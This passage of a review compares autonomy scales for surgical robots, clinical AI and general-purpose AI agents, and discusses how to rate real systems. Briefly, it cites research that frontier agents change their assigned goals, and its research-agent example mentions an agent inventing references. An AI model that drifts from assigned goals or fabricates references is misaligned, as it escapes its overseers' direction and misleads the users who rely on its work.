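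The surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete between Levels 1 and 2. With a virtual fixture at Level 1, the robot may resist a movement toward an artery, but the surgeon steers the instrument the whole time. At Level 2, the surgeon gives a command at a particular moment, such as where to place a row of stitches. The robot then drives the needle while the surgeon watches and steps in if necessary. Yang and colleagues had in mind the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which joined sections of pig intestine in 2016. According to *From the operating room to the cloud*, its stitches were more consistent than those surgeons made by hand.

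Levels 2 and 3 differ in who makes the plan. The robot moves the instruments at both levels, but at Level 2 it carries out the surgeon's plan, while at Level 3 it makes its own plan and the surgeon accepts it or picks another. At Level 4, the robot also makes the medical decisions. Yang and colleagues thought the treating physician was still largely in control at Levels 1 to 4.

### Four functions and a revised scale

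Two months after Yang's scale appeared, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body for electrical equipment, published the technical report TR 60601-4-1 (IEC, 2017). It is meant to help manufacturers with risk management and usability engineering for medical equipment that has a "degree of autonomy". The British edition, BSI's *PD IEC/TR 60601-4-1*, is labelled an informative document, so the report is not a requirement. An annex gives example methods for classifying equipment.

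*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that the IEC report describes a degree of autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. This resembles the four-part model of Parasuraman and colleagues, except that monitoring is a separate function. Nagy and Haidegger also set out a simpler six-level scale for surgery. It keeps Yang's names almost unchanged but calls Level 3 "supervised autonomy". The new name emphasizes watching the robot, whereas Yang and colleagues wrote that a surgical robot at Level 3 could work without close oversight.

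*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) criticised the IEC classification for considering only technical measures and neglecting how surgeons and robots interact. This criticism is less fair to the report as a whole, since usability engineering deals with how people use a device. The paper's own scale, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), combines Yang's levels with the four functions and with comments from surgeons.

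| LASR level | Generates the plan | Selects the plan | Executes it | Monitors it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 3 | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 4 | Robot | Robot, subject to the surgeon's approval | Robot | Robot |
| 5 | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

A surgeon may supervise at any of these levels. LASR Level 0 covers only devices without robotic equipment, so a remotely operated robot, which is Level 0 on Yang's scale, is Level 1 on the LASR scale. Yang and colleagues suggested that their Level 5 could mean a robot that can do everything a general surgeon does, while LASR Level 5 requires only that a robot perform one whole procedure, including preparation.

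The fallback rule at LASR Level 4 lets the robot ask the surgeon to take over if it becomes too uncertain, but requires it to be able to finish the operation if the surgeon does nothing. A car at SAE Level 4 can meet a similar requirement by coming to a safe stop, but a robot that has just opened an artery may have no equivalent way to stop safely.

### The robots on the American market

Lee and colleagues used LASR to rate the surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023, including older models with new clearances in that period. One researcher screened 37,981 database records, which yielded 49 robots, and checked the FDA documents against manufacturers' and distributors' websites. Each robot's most autonomous capability determined its level.

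Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3, the highest level any of them reached. One of the Level 3 robots mills bone for knee and hip surgery, one takes prostate biopsies and one extracts hair follicles for transplant.

AquaBeam and TSolution One both remove tissue without a surgeon guiding each movement, but AquaBeam is at Level 2 and TSolution One is at Level 3. The threshold between these levels depends heavily on who plans the procedure. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the surgical team has completed a treatment map. TSolution One's software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches.

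Some of the ratings are debatable. Lee and colleagues put TMINI, a robotic tool for knee surgery, at Level 2, but the surgeon holds it while it compensates for hand movements. TMINI looks more like Level 1 under Yang's distinction between continuous and discrete control.

The FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 because, it says, every system it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. If Lee and colleagues rated the 49 robots correctly, seven do not fit that description. They also saw a trend toward greater autonomy, but the evidence is weak. All three Level 3 robots were first cleared by 2015, so the trend since then consists of three new robots at Level 2.

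Autonomy did not depend on machine learning. None of the Level 3 robots had machine-learning features in its FDA documents, although the maker of the hair-transplant robot advertised some. Clinical testing data were more common at higher levels, available for all three Level 3 robots, three of the four at Level 2, and 13 of the 42 at Level 1.

The count ends in December 2023, and researchers were still quoting it in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the percentages but says the Level 3 robots can do tasks such as suturing, which none of the three does. More recent product news suggests that robots have moved little up the scale. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the da Vinci 5, the latest version of a widely used remotely operated robot, received European clearance for force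 feedback in September 2026. Force feedback lets surgeons feel resistance from the tissue, but they still make every movement, so the feature belongs at LASR Level 1.

Other papers have put the same kinds of machine at different levels. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial systems at Level 0. This agrees with Yang's treatment of remotely operated robots and differs from LASR only in the numbering.

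The disagreement over bone milling is more serious. Lee and colleagues put it at Level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* puts both it and laser eye surgery at Level 4, because the machine carries out a programmed sequence on tissue while the surgeon only supervises. This reasoning doesn't account for planning. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye before the laser starts. Under LASR, a machine that needs the surgeon to supply its parameters is at Level 2.

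### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have mostly used robots that learn their movements instead of following a program written for each task. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a robot to imitate part of a gallbladder removal. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced tests of several surgical tasks on a live animal, a pig of about 30 kg according to MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery*. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, had a robot remove the appendix from live rabbits. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controls the surgeon's camera view during an operation.

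| Experiment | Task | Subject | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Clipping and cutting during gallbladder removal | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body | 8 of 8 | Loaded clips and changed tools; no surgical intervention |
| CUHK | Holding tissue back, picking up gauze, clipping | One live pig, after tests on pig stomach tissue | Completed | Would do the rest of the operation, since these are assistive tasks |
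| Yee and colleagues | Appendix removal | Four live rabbits | 3 of 4 | Positioned the instruments and signalled each phase; finished the fourth operation by hand |
| *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* | Controlling the camera view | Two live operations | Both completed | Operated throughout; corrected the view 0 times in one operation and 4 times in the other |

All four fit Yang Level 2 best, because a person decides what the robot should do and the robot then does it without continuous control. Kim and colleagues write that their robot operated "fully autonomously", but they mean that nobody intervened during the eight runs, and they claim only "step-level autonomy". *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes loading clips and changing tools as routine help. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a long-run success rate as low as about 63%,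 the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

The robot's software has two layers. The upper layer processes the video and generates an instruction in words, either for the next task or to correct a mistake, and the lower layer turns the instruction into movement. If a clip misses the artery, for example, the robot can try again. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise such a robot and could stop it and take over at any time.

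Yee and colleagues also wanted their software to recognise the phase of the operation, but the phase it identified matched the surgeon's on only 24.6% of the control steps. The surgeon therefore pressed a key to move the robot to the next phase, for instance from lifting the appendix to approaching it with the cutting instrument. In three rabbits, the robot then worked for 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. During that time it also made the cut by electrosurgery, which passes a high-frequency current through the tissue. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped it before the learned software could act. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. Yee and colleagues cite Yang's scale and say they do not claim full autonomy.

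Both robots are at Level 2, even though one decided when to start the next task and the other waited for a surgeon. Yang's scale doesn't capture this difference because it classifies robots by who plans the strategy, and neither robot proposed one for a surgeon to approve.

In the camera experiment, the amount of human help differed between the two surgeons. A surgeon with 27 years of experience finished in 16.2 minutes, and the system ran without intervention for 90.8% of that time, with pauses only to wipe the lens. A surgeon with five years of experience took 35.4 minutes and had to adjust the view four times, so the system ran without intervention for only 76.6% of the time. Each surgeon performed one operation, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the robot was at the same level of autonomy in both operations, so a hospital could not have predicted from the level alone how much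 help it would need.

A robot's appearance is also a poor guide to its level. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (July 2026) reported that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from live pigs. Surgeons operated the robots remotely, so the robots are at Yang Level 0. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a less striking machine, a dental robot that works out the position, angle and depth of implants from a scan, then drills the bone and places the implants while tracking the patient's head movements. It ranks much higher, at Level 3 if a dentist approves the plan first.

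Surgeons may have little reason to want the highest levels. In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026; the first author is a different Yang) see minimal need to automate a whole procedure inside blood vessels and would start with the hardest parts. To remove a clot from the brain, for example, local staff with modest training could make the initial entry, and a robot could steer the catheter through the vessels. The system would propose a plan for each part and a clinician would approve it, which corresponds to Level 3 on the 2017 scale.

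### The same level at home and in surgery

Yang and colleagues warned that Level 3 could involve very different technical challenges and regulation for a home-assistance robot and a surgical robot. Their example of an artificial leg also differs from a surgical robot in how a person can approve its actions. A surgeon can study TSolution One's plan before the robot touches the bone, but someone walking downstairs cannot approve a plan for each step, and Yang and colleagues describe the leg as adjusting without any direct attention from the wearer. The leg meets the definition of Level 3 only if the wearer's wish to move counts as approval. Otherwise, it acts without approval, which LASR allows only at Level 5.

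Home robots also differ in who supervises them. In an operating room, a trained surgeon watches the robot and can take over. At home, the supervisor may be the patient, who may need the robot because they cannot do the task themselves. If a robot proposes a way to lift a frail person out of a chair and the person agrees, the arrangement has the form of Level 3, but the person may be unable to judge whether the lift is safe or to finish it if the robot fails. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) excluded home care from its study and called for separate investigation, because systems working unsupervised in the home would create their own challenges.

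The warning also applies within surgery. The hair-transplant robot and the bone-milling robot are both at LASR Level 3, but a transplant mistake may waste a graft, while a milling mistake may leave a patient with a badly fitting joint. Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure and suggest that future scales account for the surgical context.

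## Scales for general-purpose AI and AI agents

A scale for driving a car or removing a gallbladder can describe how a person and a machine divide a single job. General-purpose AI does many jobs, and the same language model can correct one user's grammar and spend an afternoon on another user's research. A scale for such systems has to grade a feature that almost all tasks share, and researchers have chosen different features.

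*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, sorts autonomy scales by whether they grade the user's role, the AI's role, or the tasks the AI performs. Other researchers grade systems by how much the AI model controls the program it runs in, or by whether the system can set its own goals.

### The user's role

Feng and colleagues name each of their five levels after what the user does.

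| Feng level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | User | Directs everything and calls on the agent for help |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan or the agent's work, or takes over a task |
| L3 | Consultant | Agent, with the user's advice | Comments, requests changes or pauses the agent |
| L4 | Approver | Agent | Answers when the agent needs approval or cannot continue |
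| L5 | Observer | Agent | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

The paper illustrates the differences between levels with a research agent that can browse the web, operate other programs, run code and write documents. At every level, the user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At L1, the user breaks the question into smaller tasks. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, and suggests code when the user opens a code editor to analyse data. It acts on a suggestion only after the user accepts it.

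At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user gives the agent the reports to read and works on the hypotheses and data analysis in parallel. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent starts repeating the same search or inventing references, the user can take over its work.

At L3, the agent proposes a plan that starts with general reading and ends with quantitative data. The user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, so the agent removes the analysis from the plan. As it works, it asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can comment on the agent's document and pause the agent, but cannot take control.

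At L4, the user decides in advance which actions need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments, chooses its own datasets and mostly ignores articles it can't open. It asks for help when it needs a password or a software key. Before writing the report, it proposes a short document in bullet points and waits for a yes or no, whereas an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

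At L5, the agent does all of this without asking anyone. If something blocks it, it keeps trying or finds another approach. The user can watch it through an activity log but can control it only with an emergency off-switch.

The threshold between L2 and L3 is unusual because the user loses the power to take over as well as some of the work. A developer could move an agent from L2 toward L3 by removing the takeover button, even if the agent's tasks stayed the same. L5 excludes any agent whose user can send it a correction, even one that runs for a week without needing anyone.

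Feng and colleagues consider different levels suitable for different tasks, rather than treating L5 as the goal. They consider L1 suitable for high-stakes expert work and L4 for tasks with many minor decisions. L5 might make sense in a closed simulation, or where the material is so complex that a user would introduce errors. They also caution against giving too much weight to the difference between L4 and L5. In their safety policies, some AI companies treat an agent's ability to complete a task unaided, such as earning its own revenue, as a warning sign. But an L4 agent that needs only one click of approval to complete the same task may be about as risky as an L5 agent that needs none.

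### Official scales in 2026

A shorter scale appears in a 2026 working paper, the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. (The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy.) According to Lassiter and Bent, it has four levels of "action autonomy":

- No-action autonomy: the system makes a recommendation, and a human decides whether to act on it.
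- Low-action autonomy: the system suggests an action and carries it out only if a human approves (human in the loop).
- Medium-action autonomy: the system acts unless a human steps in to stop it (human on the loop).
- High-action autonomy: the system acts without human involvement (human out of the loop).

These levels resemble a condensed version of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list. They are easier to apply than Feng's because they depend only on what happens around an action, but they don't show who plans the work. An agent that designs a whole research project and asks permission before each step has a low level of autonomy on this scale, and so does a program that drafts one email and asks whether to send it. One agent may also need different levels for different actions. For example, it might ask before spending money but delete its own temporary files without asking.

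Other institutional publications from 2026 put more emphasis on the limits of a particular deployment. Inria (2026), the French research institute for computer science, draws on a white paper from OWASP, a software security project, to describe supervision as a spectrum from a human in the loop to fully autonomous operation, with explicit boundaries on what an agent may decide. In May, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* proposed that each deployment have an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile" covering what people delegate to the agent, how the system works and how people oversee it. Unlike a single level, such a profile can record that an agent needs approval for payments but not for file deletion.

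### The AI's role

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades autonomy by the AI's part in the work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of the mental tasks people do. The Google DeepMind paper is better known for a separate scale of capability, which the autonomy scale depends on.

The capability scale grades AI by comparing it with people. "Emerging" AI performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" AI matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" AI the 90th and "Exceptional" AI the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. AI at each grade can be narrow, meaning that it handles a clearly defined set of tasks, or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman Narrow AI. Morris and colleagues classed the original ChatGPT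 as Emerging AGI because it could do many things, but not reliably as well as a skilled adult.

Their autonomy scale has six levels. The last column shows the capability at which they think each way of working is likely to succeed.

| Morris level | What the AI does | Example | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Nothing | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1, Tool | Automates routine sub-tasks under full human control | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
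| 2, Consultant | Does substantial work, but only when a human asks | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3, Collaborator | Works with a human as an equal | Training a chess player | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4, Expert | Leads the work, with human guidance, feedback or help | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5, Agent | Works fully autonomously | Acting as a personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

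Morris's scale and Feng's share two role names that are easy to confuse, "consultant" and "collaborator". Morris's consultant is an AI that waits for a human to ask it something, while Feng's is a human whom the AI asks. "Collaborator" describes both parties in practice, but it is Level 3 in Morris's scale and L2 in Feng's.

Morris and colleagues put the use of AI to advance science, such as protein folding, at Level 4, but this example is hard to place. A scientist who enters a protein's sequence and receives a predicted shape is still leading the work, which is closer to Level 1 or 2 by the paper's definitions. The Level 4 rating seems to reflect how impressive the AI's contribution is more than who directs the project.

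Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but that designers and users still choose among them. In their example, a car can drive itself anywhere, but someone might still want one without automation for teaching a new driver, for a driving test, for pleasure or for weather in which the sensors fail. Their scale therefore includes a level with no AI. Because a general system's abilities are uneven, it can also unlock a level of autonomy with a lower overall grade than a narrow system would need. An Emerging AGI may be poor at many tasks but summarise documents well enough to be a useful consultant.

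The upper levels depend on abilities that ordinary task scores may not measure. Morris and colleagues suggest that Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the AI is good at judging when to ask for help and understanding the people it works with. They assume that a Level 5 agent can act as people intend without continuous oversight and can still judge when to consult them. By contrast, the user of a Feng L5 agent has no way to answer a question from it.

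The links between capability and autonomy remain predictions, since the paper offers no benchmark for deciding which capability level a system has reached. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google, takes a first step by listing the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. Even with a reliable test of those aspects, researchers would need to check whether people work successfully with systems at the autonomy levels that the scores are supposed to make possible.

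*From Prompts to Context* (2026) has only three levels. As a tool, generative AI follows detailed instructions to do limited sub-tasks. As a partner, it helps shape the work, but under human guidance. As an autonomous agent, it plans and coordinates the work after people have set the goals, limits or criteria for success. The threshold between tool and partner depends on influence, so a system could become a partner by changing how its user approaches a problem, even if the user still had to start every exchange.

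### Control of the program

In an ordinary program, the developer's code determines which step comes next. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels, which rise as an AI model takes over more of that control. The last column below applies the levels to an imaginary program that handles patients' messages to a clinic.

| Mitchell level | What the model controls | In the clinic's program |
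|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | None of the program's steps | Summarises a message, which the program displays |
| Router | Which of the developer's paths the program takes | Sends the message to reception or the pharmacy |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Chooses the appointment search and fills in the dates |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take and whether to continue | Searches for a time, checks the doctor's schedule and decides when the request is complete |
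| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes and runs a program for a request the developer never planned for |

The developer decides the order of the work for a router but not for a multi-step agent. In both cases, the developer decides which functions exist. A fully autonomous agent can create new functions, so the developer cannot list in advance everything it might do.

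Mitchell and colleagues write that higher levels correspond to less input from the user and less code from the developer, but these do not always go together. The clinic's router could turn away urgent messages all night unsupervised, while a multi-step agent could wait for a nurse's approval before every step. The router would have less control over its program than the agent but more autonomy in the usual medical sense, because its decisions would take effect without a clinician's review.

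The definition of the top level also varies within the paper. In the table of levels, a fully autonomous agent creates and runs new code. Elsewhere, it does so "beyond predefined constraints", which could exclude an agent that writes code inside a locked-down environment. If Feng's research agent writes and runs its own code to analyse economic data, it could be at the top of Mitchell's table even though it still needs the user's approval for other actions. Mitchell and colleagues' argument that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents therefore covers many more systems under the first definition than under the second.

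### Setting goals

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, return to a much older scale that Zeigler published in 1990 as part of a design for intelligent control systems. As they present it, it has three levels:

1. The system achieves the objectives set for it.
2. It can adapt to changes in its environment.
3. It can develop its own objectives.

They prefer this scale to a six-level one for vehicles because it is simple and allows for a system that forms its own objectives. Its top level is close to the original Greek meaning of "autonomy", giving oneself the law, and to the philosophical idea of deciding one's own goals.

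But a system can run without supervision and still have no goals of its own. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that the OECD paper uses a thermostat as an example of a device that operates independently but cannot reason about goals. A thermostat would rank near the bottom of Zeigler's scale, even if it ran unattended for years. A system that invented its own projects but asked permission before starting each one would be at level 3.

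Adewumi and colleagues therefore add a second condition, defining fully autonomous AI as a level 3 system without responsible human oversight. They also think that level 2 autonomous weapons without such oversight could threaten humanity's existence. Even in their account, then, readers need to know both a system's level and who supervises it.

The threshold between levels 2 and 3 is also hard to locate. At L5, Feng's research agent comes up with its own research questions, but it does so to answer the user's question. Whether those count as its own objectives depends on how far they may stray from the request. Adewumi and colleagues cite 2024 work on frontier models by Meinke and colleagues as evidence that agents already change their goals. Changing an assigned goal could fit level 3, though the scale does not distinguish an ability that developers intended from a failure they wanted to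 prevent.

### Tasks and supervision

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE scale for driving automation to AI agents in general. Mirsky also starts from the SAE scale. Both new scales have six levels, but with different definitions. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the "principal" is usually the person or group directing the system, but it can be another AI system.

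| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (A.0–A.5) | Mirsky (L0–L5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Follows a fixed routine |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Supports a person's actions, for example by suggesting corrections |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control | Does well-defined sub-tasks by itself |
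| 3 | Does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Works by itself in some conditions and decides when to hand back control |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it in others | Works by itself within constraints, and a person can override it |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Works by itself in all conditions |

Applying Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels requires a list of tasks to count. SAE supplies one for driving, which includes steering and watching the road. General-purpose agents have no such list, so it is unclear what "most tasks" would mean for them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, a program that plays only the board game Go, at A.3, so they must be counting the tasks within that one job, such as evaluating positions and choosing moves. People still start the games and deal with technical problems.

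A separate scale, generality, measures breadth, from a single task (G.1) to all human cognitive tasks (G.5). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade goal complexity. At GC.1 an agent pursues one goal fairly directly, at GC.4 it balances many subgoals, and at GC.5 it can generate its own goals. This resolves some of the ambiguity in Zeigler's scale, because breaking an assigned goal into parts and inventing a new goal have separate levels.

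Their fourth dimension, efficacy, combines how much an agent can change with where it acts. An agent with little impact is at E.1 in a simulation, at E.2 if it can affect the world only through people, and at E.3 if it acts directly on physical things. The pair rated four systems on all four dimensions:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
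| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

These ratings come from April 2025 and the language models are now old, but the comparison is still useful. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both rated A.3 for autonomy, although AlphaGo plays a board game and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can operate a computer. A regulator who knew only their autonomy level would miss most of what makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet harder to govern.

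However, the dimensions overlap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate differences in efficacy with two medical systems, one that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review and one that gives treatment directly through connected devices. On most medical scales, these systems would differ in autonomy, because only the first needs a clinician's approval. Removing the physician would therefore raise a system on two of the four dimensions, efficacy and autonomy.

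Other researchers have used Mirsky's scale to describe real agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email, manage files and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. The paper put them at Mirsky L2. An L3 agent has to notice when a task is beyond it and hand control to a person, not just get stuck and wait, and these agents could not do so reliably.

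The same agents could rank much higher on another scale. An agent that writes and runs its own shell commands could fit the top level of Mitchell's table, since shell commands are a kind of code. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but whether that is true depends on which scale's top level they mean.

### Does autonomy follow from capability?

*Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) grades research agents on their capabilities in several areas and gives each agent the level of its weakest area. An agent with Level 3 capabilities in experiments but Level 2 in reasoning and forming hypotheses is therefore at Level 2. Shujaat's dental scale and Lee's scale for surgical robots instead use the most advanced function. The first rule suits research agents because their weakest capability limits how much of a project scientists can leave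 to them, while a medical device's most advanced function may be the one that most needs safeguards.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical requirements for five levels, AAI-0 to AAI-4, which run from scripted automation to full AGI. At AAI-1, for example, an agent must be able to use at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions change slightly. AAI-2 requires, among other things, self-improvement that continues for seven consecutive days in at least one domain. Adding an approval button would not lower an agent's level on such a scale, because the agent would still have the same capabilities.

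Feng and colleagues object to tying autonomy to capability. They argue that powerful models can be effective at every level of autonomy, and that earlier frameworks, including Morris's and Mitchell's, associate such models only with the higher levels. This is not quite fair to Morris and colleagues, who say that the best level for a task may be lower than the highest one available. Both groups accept that a very capable system can work at a low level of autonomy.

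The two scales differ more over weak systems that run unsupervised. Feng and colleagues count these as autonomous, while Morris and colleagues expect their Level 5 only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Much of this disagreement is about what it means to reach a level. Morris and colleagues predict when a way of working is likely to succeed and people are likely to adopt it. Feng's levels describe how a developer has arranged the user's involvement, regardless of how well the agent works. If a developer gave an incompetent agent control of an email account and left the user with only an off-switch, the agent would be at Feng L5 but would lack the capability that Morris and colleagues expect at Level 5.

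Some levels also require abilities that a developer cannot simply choose to give an agent. A developer can remove an approval step, but making an agent recognise its own limits, as Mirsky L3 requires, is a technical problem. Feng L4 similarly requires the agent to know which actions are important enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question.

The proposed test for measuring autonomy depends partly on capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and the user becomes more involved in each later round until the agent reaches a chosen pass mark. The least involvement with which it succeeds determines its level. A better model, easier tasks or a lower pass mark could therefore raise the agent's level without any change to the controls it offers the user. The test measures the highest level at which the agent can do the work acceptably, which may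 not be the level its developer has chosen for the product.

Lassiter and Bent agree with Feng and colleagues that capability benchmarks are not enough. They claim that most evaluations of autonomy rely on such benchmarks, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned their levels by describing how each system works, without running any benchmark. The criticism applies better to their wording, since each level from A.1 to A.5 describes what a system "can" or "is able to" do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also expect that better reasoning may increase an agent's autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues would say that it increases capability and leaves the developer to decide what to do with it.

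Autonomy is a design choice when a level describes only what an agent may do without its user, but it also depends on capability when a level requires the agent to succeed or to know when to ask for help. An agent could usefully have two ratings on the same scale, one for the level at which it runs and one for the highest level at which tests show it works. For the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, the first rating might well be higher than the second, because they could act on their owners' files and email but could not reliably tell when to stop.

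## How a system is assigned a level

Most scales define their levels but don't explain how to apply them. To rate a system, a rater has to decide exactly what to rate, find out how it works, establish who approves its output, who monitors it and who takes over from it, and then choose the level that fits best. Two raters who agree on the definitions can still disagree at any of these steps.

Two clinical systems illustrate the procedure. IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions in a pilot that Utah announced in January 2026.

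### Choosing what to rate

A rater could assess an AI model, a product built on it, one function of that product, or one use of that function. A model rarely has a level of its own, because the same model can run under close supervision in one product and unsupervised in another.

A whole product is often too broad to be assigned one level. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes a company that already offered a health chatbot and $39 video visits with physicians. A pilot added the renewal of existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agreement covers only the renewals, and a rating should also cover only them, because the chatbot and the video visits leave people with quite different duties.

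Even a single function may need several ratings. The agreement listed about 190 drugs, and in May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed special rules for some of them:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Screen for bleeding and other dangers before each refill and send any "yes" to a physician; require a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that |
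| Short, tapering courses of steroids | No autonomous renewal |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Require a physician visit at day 60 and every quarter after that |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a recent blood test and a physician visit at day 90 |

Under these rules, the same software could renew a cholesterol drug by itself but have no authority to renew a short course of steroids. Shujaat's and Lee's rule, that the most advanced function sets the level, would give every renewal the same level as the cholesterol renewal. That would mislead a pharmacist who wants to know whether a physician has seen a particular prescription. The list of drugs can also change during a pilot. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah has since dropped two drugs from it.

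### Reading the intended use

The obvious starting point for rating a medical device is its intended use, the developer's official statement of what the product is for, who uses it and on whom. The retinopathy screener is fairly easy to rate from its developers' description. According to *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, it gives a diagnostic recommendation where the patient receives care, without a physician or anyone else interpreting the images. The FDA authorised it after a preregistered clinical trial, one whose plan the researchers had recorded in advance. It went through the agency's "de novo" route for new kinds of device, and no earlier approval could serve as a guide. The paper describes work that its authors took part in, so it is not an independent assessment.

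Abramoff and colleagues also call a medical system autonomous only if its creator accepts medical liability for it, a condition most scales leave out. It was unclear whether Doctronic accepted this liability. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the company had malpractice insurance for its AI, but Utah objected in its May memorandum to terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". By Abramoff's definition, that clause could stop the system from counting as autonomous even if no physician reviewed any renewals. A rater who wants to know who makes the decision should therefore record liability separately.

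The prescription pilot has no comparable FDA authorisation. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The agreement with the state therefore has to serve as the intended-use statement, and a hasty reader could misjudge how much physician review it requires. According to its summary, the AI will operate "with physician review", but under a later passage, approved renewals will go directly to the pharmacy, and a physician will check them beforehand only for the first 250 patients.

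Second-hand descriptions are even less reliable. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the system "autonomous AI". A commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), also called it autonomous but mentioned the review of the first 250 patients. Becker's wrote that the AI worked "without physician involvement", then described physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. That would require physicians to check far more prescriptions in advance than the agreement does.

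### Who approves, monitors and takes over

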